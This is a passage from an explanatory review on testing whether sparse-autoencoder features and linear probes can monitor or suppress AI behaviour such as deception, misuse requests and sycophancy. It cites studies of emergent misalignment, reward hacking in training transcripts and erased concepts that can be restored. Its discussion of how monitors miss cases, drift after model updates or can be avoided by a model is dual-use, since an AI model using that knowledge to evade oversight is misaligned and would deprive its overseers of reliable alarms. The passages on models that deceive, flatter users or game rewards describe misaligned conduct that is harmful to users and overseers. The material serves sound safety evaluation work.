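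This happened in the toy model. For the five silent matches that came from opposite pairs, ablation had no effect, but steering with the correct sign moved the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. A better SAE doesn't fix this, because it only learns the shared direction more precisely. A monitor could avoid this problem by reading the encoder's score before ReLU, where deception would appear as a negative number.

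Bal's results sometimes don't fit the question of high AUC and weak effect. A feature that never fires on its concept would fail any AUC test, so the audit is evidence against relying on the angle between directions, as in the truth-probe study. The audit also rests on a single training run for each SAE. When Bal applied it to a published SAE for GPT-2, only 7 of 83 concepts had a match, even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven matched features never fired. With so few matches, the true share that never fire could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

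### Cases where the two agree

Sparse features that detect a concept sometimes also have a causal effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that takes one camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction, proposes 50 paths and picks one. They trained SAEs on the planner's query, a single vector that combines these inputs before the planner proposes any paths.

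In this study, groups of features recovered the route instruction (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the instruction was one of the planner's inputs. In a better test, the researchers edited a photograph to turn a green light red, or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and kept the other inputs fixed. They recorded how much each feature changed between the original and edited images, then amplified the same features directly and measured the change in braking.

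Features that became more active when a red light, stop sign or pedestrian appeared had a modest tendency to increase braking when amplified. A feature's response to the image and its effect on braking went in the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so the response accounted for about 3% of the variation in the effect. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that respond to the image do not translate cleanly into braking. They compared only planned paths, without having a car drive them, and flaws in the edited images could have affected the results.

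OpenAI researchers reported a stronger case in 2025, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code, and the model then began to misbehave on unrelated questions. They compared SAE features before and after the fine-tuning and found one they called a "toxic persona" feature. Its activity helped predict whether a fine-tuned model would misbehave. Steering towards it made the original model misbehave, and steering away from it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Detection here meant telling misbehaving models from normal ones, which is easier than picking out single deceptive replies in traffic.

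These cases differ from the failures most clearly in how the researchers found the features. The SAE features with the best AUC in AxBench and the hallucination feature that had no effect when steered were good detectors, but nobody had selected them for their effect. The OpenAI team steered with its candidates and picked out the one that most strongly influenced misbehaviour. ReFT-r1, the AxBench method that did well on both detection and steering, had been trained for both. Some of the agreement between detection and effect in such cases comes from this selection, so it needs checking on new prompts.

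Both studies that found agreement also looked for features that responded to a single change, either in a traffic light or from a round of fine-tuning, instead of comparing two collections of unrelated texts. This removes many of the accidental differences that can make a feature look like a detector. The driving study had a further advantage because its planner builds paths from the one vector that the SAE reads. This leaves less room for a second copy of the information to take over than in a language model, which has many tokens and layers.

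The driving features were tested with controlled edits and were in a favourable location, but detection and effect agreed only weakly. The researchers had picked these features for their response to the image, not for their effect on braking. This suggests that selection by effect is the most important of the three conditions, but two studies of such different systems can't settle the question, and nobody has yet varied the conditions one at a time in the same model.

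## Deciding whether a feature is good enough for monitoring

A monitor has to catch enough instances of its concept in real traffic without raising more false alarms than people can review. An operator can turn this requirement into a series of tests and set the pass marks before seeing any results. For example, an operator might use a deception feature to monitor 100,000 replies a day, of which about 100 are deceptive. The operator wants to catch at least half of the deceptive replies, and reviewers can read about 100 false alarms a day.

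### Input, output or intention

The right test data depend on what the alarm is supposed to report.

- An **input** monitor reports something about the user's request, such as that it asks for help with a cyberattack. This is true or false whatever the model does next.
- An **output** monitor reads a reply while the model is writing it and can stop the rest. It checks the reply many times, so the operator should count false alarms per reply, not per token.
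- An **intention** monitor reports that the model is about to do something, or has a purpose that its text doesn't reveal.

People can label requests and finished replies by reading them, but they have to label an intention based on what the model does later, or on an experiment that gives it a reason to deceive. The evaluator should also score only the tokens before the deception starts. Otherwise, a feature that responds to the words of a lie could be mistaken for one that detects the plan to lie.

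### Recall at the rate reviewers can afford

The evaluator measures recall at the threshold that gives about 100 false alarms in 100,000 replies, a false positive rate of 0.1%. With 3,000 honest replies, only three score above this threshold, so the estimated false positive rate has a relative standard error of nearly 60%. The monitor might raise 40 false alarms a day or 160. With 30,000 honest replies, the relative standard error falls to 18%.

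Recall is uncertain too. If the feature catches 120 of 200 deceptive replies, its recall is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%, so it meets the 50% requirement. If it catches 12 of 20, the recall is the same but the interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the evaluator needs more examples to tell whether it meets the requirement.

If the feature fails because it is zero on many positive examples, the evaluator can use the encoder's score from before the cutoff is applied, add features for the missed subtypes, or train a linear probe.

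A feature that reaches high recall only with too many false alarms can still work as the first stage of a cascade, in which a slower, more accurate classifier checks its alarms before people see them. At the looser threshold in the earlier precision example, the monitor caught 90 positives and raised 4,995 false alarms. If a second classifier kept 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, reviewers would receive 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, compared with 60 true alarms and about 100 false ones from the strict threshold alone. This gain disappears if the second classifier makes the same mistakes as the feature.

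### New sources and long texts

The next test uses data from sources that played no part in choosing the feature or its threshold, such as another product or another team's prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used this kind of test on probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and chose each threshold using validation data from different sources than the test data.

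| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| Selected probe, best short window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

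The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about one nine-thousandth of such a prompt, so it barely changes the mean probe's score. Maximum scores have the opposite problem because they tend to rise with prompt length. The selected probe takes a weighted average within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, lowering its miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

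To deal with length, Goodfire cut Rakuten's messages into 128-token sections that overlap by 32 tokens, which keeps the activations comparable. But a 900,000-token prompt would contain about 9,400 sections. If errors in different sections were independent, the monitor could flag only about one section in ten million to flag only 0.1% of prompts that long. Errors usually aren't independent, so the operator should set the threshold on whole texts of realistic length.

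If a monitor fails on a new source, the evaluator should read the errors before adding that source to the training data, because the errors may show that the monitor relies on a shortcut. After any repair, the evaluator should test the monitor on another untouched source.

### Results by subgroup

A feature can have acceptable overall recall and still miss every example in a subgroup. If it catches 120 of 150 scams and none of 50 deceptive omissions, its overall recall is 60%. The operator should set a minimum recall for each known subtype, language and product, and collect enough positive examples of each to test whether the feature meets it.

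False alarm rates also need to be broken down by type of prompt. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. A company whose customers are mostly security engineers would see a rate closer to 6.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the same cybersecurity questions.

When the operator knows the group at run time, as with language, a separate threshold for each group may be enough. Detecting a missed subtype usually requires another feature or a probe trained on that subtype. If neither works, the operator should record that the monitor doesn't cover the subtype and find another way to watch for it.

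### Gain over cheaper monitors

A feature can pass all these tests and still add nothing to a classifier that reads the text, as happened with activations in the driving audit. To check for this, the evaluator should set the text classifier and the combined monitor to the same false positive rate and run both on the same positives.

Suppose the text classifier catches 110 of 200 deceptive replies and the combined monitor catches 122, adding 16 that the classifier missed and losing 4 that it caught. The standard error of the difference depends on how many replies changed, and here it is about √20, or 4.5, so a gain of 12 is unlikely to be chance. If the combined monitor had added 60 and lost 48, the standard error would be about 10.4, and the same gain could easily be chance.

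Evaluations often omit this comparison. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* cites linear probes for strategic deception that had reported AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 but no word-based baseline or random-direction control. Its own audit of compliance monitors found that activation scores followed how risky a text sounded, not whether it broke the written rule. An evaluator can check for this by changing the rule to permit the conduct while keeping the conversation the same. If the monitor still flags the conversation, it is detecting risky-sounding text, and the operator should either describe it that way or retrain it on pairs that differ only in the rule.

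Activations do sometimes add information. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations to detect harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On past attempts to get around the model's safeguards, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a text classifier than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with those of one text classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers tuned the averaging weights on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well.

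The operator should run the same comparison between the SAE feature and a linear probe. If the probe has higher recall on new sources, the operator should use the probe for the alarm. The feature may still help reviewers understand what set the alarm off.

### After the model changes

An operator may replace or modify the model but keep the same monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested linear probes for four concepts on two models after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when applied to a quantised model.

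Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for a refusal-related probe. The 2,520 cases include the same probes at several layers and with several random training samples, so they are far from independent. Recall at a strict threshold could also fall sharply when AUC changed little. For a monitor of high-stakes conversations, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 points.

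Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also kept the old threshold after changing the model, as an operator might. They had set it to flag 1% of benign prompts. When they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by less than 0.006. Between two later versions of the instruction-following model, recall fell from 74% to 37%, and AUC again barely changed.

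Across 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Eight of the ten increases were in a group of nine comparisons, mostly between a base model and an instruction-following one, which is a larger change than most routine updates. In the other nine, which covered later releases and further training steps, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

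False alarms are simple to fix. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that 1% scored above it. In the first group, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold this way needs no new labels, but it can't detect a loss of recall. To detect that, the operator also has to keep labelled positives of every subtype and rerun them.

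Duan instead mapped the new model's activations back onto the old model's. This repair also needs no labels, and it met his criteria for recovering AUC in all 111 cases that needed repair. But when Shire and Kim tried two such maps, one left the false positive rate at the old threshold off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. An operator who realigns the activations therefore still has to reset the threshold.

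Both studies used linear probes. An SAE feature could be more fragile than a probe, because the encoder sets the feature to zero when it falls below a cutoff. A shift in the model's activations could push the feature below that cutoff, and changing the alarm threshold could not then recover the signal.

### A schedule for retesting

The results on updates suggest testing after every change to the model. The other intervals below are a reasonable starting point for a busy service, but they don't come from a study.

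| When | What to test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to the weights, number format, system prompt or SAE | Stored benign texts and labelled positives of each subtype | Changes in the false positive rate or recall caused by the model |
| After fine-tuning | The same, plus a newly trained linear probe | Whether the concept is still readable but in a different direction |
| Every week | Number of alarms and share that reviewers confirm, by group | Sudden changes in traffic |
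| Every quarter | New positives and a random sample of replies that raised no alarm | Missed subtypes and shortcuts that no longer work |
| Before adding a language, a product or longer texts | The full set of acceptance tests | Failures on the new data |

Stored examples can reveal changes in the model but not in the traffic, so the quarterly test needs new ones. Randomly sampling replies the monitor didn't flag is an inefficient way to find them. If the monitor misses 40 deceptive replies in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 2,500 to find one on average. Writing new deceptive examples takes less work, although they may differ from real ones. A monitor can also get worse if training rewards the model for avoiding alarms or if users adapt to them.

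### What developers have put into use

Google DeepMind's results informed probes now used in public versions of Gemini. The error rates in the table above come from the research, so the deployed probes may perform differently. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Using a probe first and sending only uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

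Anthropic tested a cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. A linear probe read each exchange while the model was writing and passed suspicious ones to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and that the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about 40 times less compute than running a single text classifier on every exchange.

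The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than that. Recall on this traffic is unknown, because nobody knows how many harmful requests it contained. In earlier tests, the probe alone flagged more harmless science requests than the text classifiers did, so it is better suited to a first stage than to making the final decision.

Rakuten's monitor is the only one of these that uses SAE features. It reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the one that answers customers. Goodfire reports an F1 of 96% for finding personal information, compared with 51% when the team prompted the same small model to do it. Prompting larger models gave similar accuracy but cost about 10 times as much with GPT-5 Mini and 500 times as much with Claude Opus 4.1.

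Anthropic has also used SAE features to find transcripts worth reading when auditing its models before release, according to the system cards it publishes with new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists monitoring of feature activations among its follow-ups to cases where the model deceived by omission. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, it describes SAE features as one of several practical tools it tried for investigating the model's behaviour.

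In 2026, Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview's activations on a large scale in transcripts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards the model for good results. According to *Section 4b*, a page in a set of third-party notes on the model's card, an automated pipeline sampled transcripts and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception or reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) reached their 99th percentile. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for concerning behaviour. Another page, *White-Box Interpretability*, adds that Anthropic used gradient attribution to identify which features were causally important. To monitor cyber misuse, Anthropic instead used probes, which covered three categories of activity according to *Section 3*.

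A percentile cutoff sets how many transcripts people or later filters have to examine, but not how many of the flags are correct. About 1% of the scored material lies above the 99th percentile even if the model never misbehaves. A percentile cutoff is useful for finding examples, but an operator who needs an alarm has to measure recall and false positives on labelled data.

### Must a monitor read something the model uses?

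One view is that a feature is good enough for monitoring if it reliably indicates a concept, even if changing the feature wouldn't change the output. Similarly, a doctor can use a fever to detect an infection even though lowering the temperature won't cure it. Rakuten's monitor supports this view. It reads one model while another writes the answer, so nothing it reads can influence that answer, yet it finds personal information well enough for Rakuten to use it.

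The opposing view is that a monitor may be detecting a confound and will fail unnoticed when the confound's link to the concept changes. Suppose the deception feature responds to formal language. At first, 90 of the 100 deceptive replies and 1% of the honest ones are formal, so the monitor raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. Then the model changes and writes only 10 of its 100 deceptive replies formally. Total alarms fall from 1,089 to 1,009, which few operators would notice. Reviewers now confirm 10 cases instead of 90, so the model appears to have become more honest.

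Barez and colleagues note that an accurate probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the concept, or information that later layers never use. Only the first is a defect in a monitor, because a monitor can still detect the concept well from unused information as long as the model keeps writing that information into its activations.

### The LessWrong necessity check

In 2026 an independent researcher proposed a test for such monitors in a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety. The researcher studied linear directions for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in four model families. Adding or subtracting each direction changed the behaviour, but removing it from the activation did not always reduce the behaviour. In Gemma-2, removing a refusal direction built from the difference in means raised the refusal rate by 3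 percentage points.

The author's explanation is that a difference in means can mix the concept with something else that varies within each class, such as sentence length or formality. The proposed check has four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary difference in means, and a corrected version that first removes the largest direction of variation within the classes.
2. If the cosine similarity between the two is at least 0.80, use the ordinary direction. Otherwise, use the corrected one.
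3. Remove the chosen direction at every token and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Accept the direction only if the 95% interval for the change excludes zero on the expected side.

In Gemma-2, the corrected direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. The check accepted 17 of 22 combinations of model, feature and method as causal and flagged the other 5. According to the post, all 22 results were correct.

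This result comes from a forum post and is weaker than it sounds. The author chose the 0.80 cutoff using the same 22 cases it was tested on. No case fell between 0.55 and 0.92, so any cutoff in that range would have given the same answers. The last two steps are themselves an ablation test, so the perfect score mostly shows that the cosine rule picked a suitable direction when one existed. The post's text also gives a detection AUC of at least 0.91 throughout, but its table lists 0.49 for one Mistral direction. The author warns that the check may not carry over to SAEs, and that other components might restore what the ablation removed.

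### What a necessity test can and can't tell an operator

A sound monitor can fail the test when another feature carries the same information. Rejecting it on that basis would discard a good alarm.

A causal feature can also miss many cases. Suppose one feature drives 40 of the 100 deceptive replies and the other 60 arise in a different way. Removing the feature prevents 40 deceptive replies, a large effect, so it would pass the necessity test. But if it doesn't activate on the other 60, its recall is only 40%, which is below the operator's requirement of 50%.

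A feature can pass the causal test and still track a confound instead of the concept. If a model deceives more often in role-play, removing a role-play feature may reduce deception, but an alarm on that feature would still go off in harmless role-play and miss lies told elsewhere. The direct test for a confound is to vary it separately from the concept, for example with honest role-play and with deception in ordinary conversation.

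A necessity test can give a minimum for a feature's recall. Setting a feature to zero can't change a reply on which it was already zero. If zeroing it prevents 60 of 100 deceptive replies, with no other randomness between the runs, the feature must have been active on at least those 60. Its recall on these replies is therefore at least 60% at a threshold just above zero, but it could be lower at the stricter threshold the monitor will use. The test puts no upper limit on the false alarm rate, and this reasoning doesn't apply to edits that also add to inactive features, such as mean ablation.

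Directions that detect a concept well sometimes also affect the model's behavior. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares three directions linked to a model's tendency to give in. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the 0.632 score was significantly better than chance. Removing the one with a score of 0.778 reduced how often the model changed its answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to establish a rule, and Xun's probes rarely steered the model despite AUCs of at least 0.99. A low score is at most a reason to doubt that a direction affects behavior.

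How much causal evidence a monitor needs depends on what it reports. If it reports something about the input, the operator can skip the ablation, because the label doesn't depend on what the model does. The operator can usually skip it for an output in progress too, because people can check the text. An intention, such as an intention to deceive, is harder to check, and test cases built in an experiment may share a confound that real cases lack. For monitors of intentions, evidence that the model uses the feature to produce the behaviour gives some reason to expect the alarm to work outside the experiment. If ablating the feature has no effect, the operator should look for duplicate features before rejecting the monitor, and should rely on it only if it also detects deception in experiments built in quite different ways.

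## Deciding whether a feature is good enough for suppression

An operator who suppresses a feature wants the model to deceive less, stay useful, and not find another way to deceive. A high AUC establishes none of these, so suppression needs its own tests, again with pass marks set in advance. Suppose a model deceives on 40% of a set of prompts written to tempt it. The operator might require that suppression:

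- lowers the rate to 10% or less on new prompts
- lowers it by more than any matched control does
- breaks at most 1% of replies
- costs at most one point on each test of an unrelated ability
- still works on new kinds of prompt and after a search for other routes to the behaviour

These figures are only an example. A more dangerous behaviour would call for a lower limit than 10%.

### Selecting features by their effect

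Detection scores are a poor way to shortlist features for suppression, partly because too many features pass. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used SAE features to remove concepts from an image generator, and even randomly chosen features distinguished the concepts much better than chance. It is better to rank features by attribution and then ablate the highest-ranked ones.

OpenAI researchers moved towards this approach in late 2025. The method that had found the "toxic persona" feature shortlisted features by how much their activity changed after fine-tuning, so it needed two closely related models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a single model that sometimes misbehaved. They sampled a bad reply and a good reply to the same prompt, and estimated how much each feature had contributed to each reply:

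δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation on a prompt token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d is the feature's decoder direction, and g is the gradient of the reply's loss (its negative log-probability). A positive δ means that moving the activation back to its average along d would make the reply less likely.

For example, suppose the activation extends 3 units along d, compared with 1 on average, and g · d is −0.2 for a deceptive reply. Then δ is 0.4, so removing the excess would multiply that reply's probability by about e^−0.4, or 0.67. If g · d is 0.1 for the honest reply, δ is −0.2 and that reply would become more likely. The feature's score on this token is the difference between the two δ values, 0.6. Features are ranked by their average score over tokens and pairs of replies.

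The formula uses the activation's whole component along d instead of the feature's value, so it can give a high score to a feature that the encoder has set to zero. An operator who plans to zero the feature's value should use the earlier attribution formula for zero ablation.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on two models. One was fine-tuned to give false health information (35 pairs of replies), and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't (148 pairs). They steered with each of the method's top 100 features and had GPT-5 grade the results. For both models, more of these features changed the behaviour than did the top 100 chosen by activation difference, and the average change was larger.

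Steering towards one feature increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, in both cases more than steering towards any other feature tested. The texts that activated it most were heated political arguments, so someone searching feature descriptions for dishonesty or bad advice would probably have missed it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of attribution, because the two rankings also used different data. One compared two replies from the same model, and the other compared two models. The 53% and 40% figures come from amplifying the feature, not removing it.

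### Confirming necessity on held-out prompts

The operator next ablates the shortlisted features on prompts from sources that were not used to choose them. The test should use exactly the edit that will run in deployment, on the same tokens and with the same group of features.

Suppose the unedited model deceives on 160 of 400 new prompts. With the features removed, 136 of those replies become honest and 4 honest ones become deceptive, which leaves 28 deceptive replies, or 7%. The drop is 33 points with a standard error of about 2.5, so chance can't explain it. The 95% interval for the remaining rate runs from about 4.9% to 9.9%, just under the 10% limit. If 36 deceptive replies had remained, the drop would still have been clear, but the interval would have reached 12% and the operator would have needed more prompts.

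The operator then repeats the ablation with matched control sets. If 19 random control sets all leave the rate at 37% or more, the chosen set has the largest effect of the 20 sets. If the chosen features were no different from the rest, this would happen by chance one time in 20, or one time in 100 with 99 control sets.

Passing this test shows that a feature is necessary, but not that its effect is large. If suppressing a feature lowers deception from 40% to 25% while the controls have no effect, the feature is necessary for some of the deception, but the model still deceives on a quarter of these prompts.

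### Tracing the effect against the dose

Setting the feature to zero may do more damage than a smaller reduction, or it may not be enough. The operator can find out by scaling the feature down in steps. These invented results show a common trade-off:

| Feature's value, as a share of normal | Deceptive replies | Broken replies | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 0% | 70% |
| 50% | 22% | 0% | 70% |
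| 25% | 13% | 0.5% | 70% |
| 0% | 7% | 1% | 69.5% |
| −50% | 4% | 14% | 58% |

Only full removal meets all the limits here. The last row has the lowest deception rate, but that edit has begun to break the model.

The curve also shows how much room for error there is. If deception stayed near 40% until the feature was almost zero and then fell suddenly, a slight change in the feature's scale after a model update could undo the suppression. A gradual curve is safer. The operator should choose the dose on the selection prompts and confirm it on new prompts.

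### Comparing the feature with a dense edit

The operator should also check whether suppression needs an SAE. The alternative is a dense edit, which changes the activation along one direction computed from labelled examples, without splitting the activation into features. Supporters of SAE features expect editing them to change behaviour more than a dense edit of the same size.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, tested this claim by measuring how sparse and dense edits changed chat models' replies to harmful requests. They compared the size of edits that changed behaviour equally, along with the damage those edits did to other abilities. They also compared how much edits of equal size changed behaviour.

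When the researchers applied both edits at the same layer of Gemma-2-9B, the dense edit changed 3 to 29 percentage points more of the replies than the sparse edit did. Their first comparison, between edits of equal size, had favored the sparse edit by 7 to 10 points, but it applied the sparse edit at one layer and divided the dense edit across every layer, so the dense edit made only a small change at each.

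They also tried a dense edit restricted to the span of the chosen features' decoder directions. It outperformed the sparse method by 1 to 20 points, although the smallest gap could have been due to chance. The sparse method's apparent advantage on this model therefore came largely from an unequal comparison.

On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, the sparse edit kept a large advantage over the all-layer dense edit. The researchers didn't run the same-layer comparison on those models, so it is unclear whether the sparse edit would still have an advantage there.

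The study also guarded against two ways of miscounting. The first safeguard was a **coherence gate**, under which a reply counted as harmful only if a safety classifier flagged it and it passed automatic checks on length, variety of words, share of letters and repeated phrases. Without the gate, the classifier sometimes counted gibberish as harmful. A person read 30 flagged replies that failed the gate, and all 30 were broken text. Of 30 flagged replies that passed it after a sparse edit, 25 were really harmful. Only one person labelled the sample, so this is a rough check.

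The other safeguard was a second judge, a classifier trained to decide whether a reply did what the harmful request asked. The two judges gave broadly similar rates of harmful replies on the larger models. On Gemma-2-2B, the first judge classified 48% of replies as harmful after one sparse edit, while the second classified fewer than 1% as harmful. Their rates were much closer for a dense edit of the same model, at 42% and 36%. Most of the sparse edit's apparent effect on the small model therefore came from replies that sounded unsafe but didn't carry out the request.

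An operator who suppresses deception faces the opposite risk. A judge that checks for lies may rate gibberish as honest, so the operator needs to count broken replies separately. The second judge should use a different method from the first, such as comparing the reply with the facts instead of rating how deceptive it sounds.

Which method works better can also depend on whether the edit strengthens or weakens a behavior. When Luo and colleagues strengthened refusal instead of weakening it, dense steering preserved more of the model's other abilities. The fair baseline for a deception feature is therefore a dense edit of the same size at the same layer, applied to reduce deception.

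### Measuring harm to unrelated abilities

Broad tests of ability can miss serious damage. As a control, Luo and colleagues removed a large set of random features from Gemma-2-9B. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely moved, from 69% to 68%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, fell from 70% to 38%. Refusals of harmless requests barely increased, so an operator who checked only knowledge and refusals would have missed the damage. Multi-step reasoning may suffer more because one mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong.

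The test set should therefore cover maths, programming, long tasks and general knowledge. It should also include legitimate tasks that involve the suppressed concept, because these are the most likely to depend on the same feature. If the concept is deception, the model should still be able to explain how a scam works, recognise a lie in a document and write a story with a dishonest character.

Showing that an edit causes little harm takes many questions. Suppose it changes 90 of 3,000 answers, making 50 wrong and 40 right. The net loss is 0.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.95 points to a gain of 0.3, so the edit meets the one-point limit. With 300 questions, 5 new errors and 4 corrections, the net loss is the same, but the interval extends to a loss of 2.3 points. A small test may find no significant harm because it has too few questions to detect it.

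The operator can also look for unintended changes inside the model. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), another method for removing concepts from image generators, compares feature activations before and after the edit. A precise edit should change them only on prompts about the target concept. This check may reveal side effects that no benchmark covers, but a change in activations isn't necessarily harmful, so the operator still has to test the model's abilities directly.

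### Full removal or partial suppression

If a feature has legitimate uses, setting it to zero everywhere may do avoidable damage. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared full removal with methods that reduce a unit's value only partly or only in some cases. They applied each method to SAE features and to ordinary neurons in two language models, using texts labelled for concepts such as parts of speech, emotions and news topics.

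SAE features were still often shared between concepts. When the researchers listed the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech, about 18% of the listed features in an SAE with 16,000 features were shared by all four, compared with 38% of the listed neurons. Completely removing a shared unit affects every concept that uses it.

Their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), uses the fact that a shared feature may take different values for different concepts. It estimates the probability π that a value x came from the target concept, treating all concepts as equally common, and replaces x with

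(1 − π)x

It does this only for values within 2.5 standard deviations of the feature's mean for the target concept, because its estimates are less reliable farther from the mean. It leaves other values unchanged.

Suppose a feature averages 6 on deceptive replies and 3 on honest ones, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. APP then acts on values between 3.5 and 8.5:

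| Original value | Estimated probability of deception | Value after APP | Value after full removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 18% | 3.3 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 50% | 2.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 99% | 0.07 | 0 |
| 9 | over 99% | 9 | 0 |

The method's advantage is that it preserves most of the honest activity. The last row shows a weakness for safety work, since the method doesn't change the strongest sign of deception. An operator could fix this by removing everything above the window.

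The assumption that concepts are equally common is also wrong for rare behaviour. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, only about 8% of the replies with a feature value of 6 are deceptive, but APP removes nearly all of the feature from all of them. The operator may accept this, but should know that most of the edited replies are honest.

In the experiments, partial methods beat full removal in most cases, and APP raised perplexity the least, so it did the least damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Partial methods also benefited more from editing SAE features instead of neurons. With APP, SAE features gave better results in 38 of 40 comparisons, compared with only 19 of 40 with full removal, about the number expected by chance.

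Another partial method, AURA, reduces every unit with an AUC above 0.5 by an amount that depends on its AUC. It worked better on SAE features than on neurons in all 40 comparisons. Detection scores can therefore help guide suppression when the edit covers many features. The comparisons didn't include attribution, so they don't show whether AUC is a better guide.

The main measure was the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. A method that lowers accuracy by 80 points on the target and 50 on the others gets the same score as one that lowers it by 30 on the target and zero on the others. The first method removes much more of the target concept but also does much more damage to the others, so an operator needs both numbers. The tests used classification tasks, so these results may not carry over to a behaviour such as deception in long replies.

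### Retesting for the concept after removal

A model can stop showing a behaviour in ordinary tests but still be capable of it. This is easiest to see in image generators, where developers try to erase concepts such as a protected character. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns random noise into a picture step by step.

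Simple retesting already found many failures. In 21% of the cases the researchers tried, both the original model and the edited one drew the concept properly. After the researchers excluded combinations of method and concept with too few usable cases, 67 of the original 78 combinations remained.

The researchers trained SAEs only on the original model and used them to read both the original and edited models. To find features for a cat, for example, they compared prompts that differed only in asking for a cat or a dog. They selected features that responded to the concept in the original model but responded less after the edit. On new scenes, these features had an average AUC of 0.75 in the original model and 0.55 in the edited ones. Some of that drop came from the selection method, which favored features whose response weakened. Still, an auditor who read only these features might have concluded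 that the concept was almost gone.

The researchers then took the original model's typical response on about 30 of the features and added it to the edited model's activations as it generated new scenes. According to an image classifier, this brought the concept back in 40 of the 67 combinations, whereas random directions of the same size rarely did. The 40 combinations each succeeded under at least one of two rules for choosing where to intervene. One rule succeeded in 22 combinations and the other in 37. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, and artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos in 14 of 39.

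The edited model could therefore still turn the concept's direction into a picture. The audit doesn't establish how much information about the concept the edited model retained, because the added direction came from the original model and carried information of its own. In an early version of the test, adding the cat direction put cats in 29 of 40 pictures generated with a dog prompt.

The researchers call the main results exploratory because they made some choices after seeing test results. The classifier also sometimes accepted pictures that showed cat fur but no cat. The researchers therefore repeated the test for one cat erasure with settings fixed in advance. The cat returned in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for random directions and 21 for the original model. In a separate sample judged by people, 10 of 20 pictures showed a recognisable cat in the right scene, compared with 1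 of 20 for the random control.

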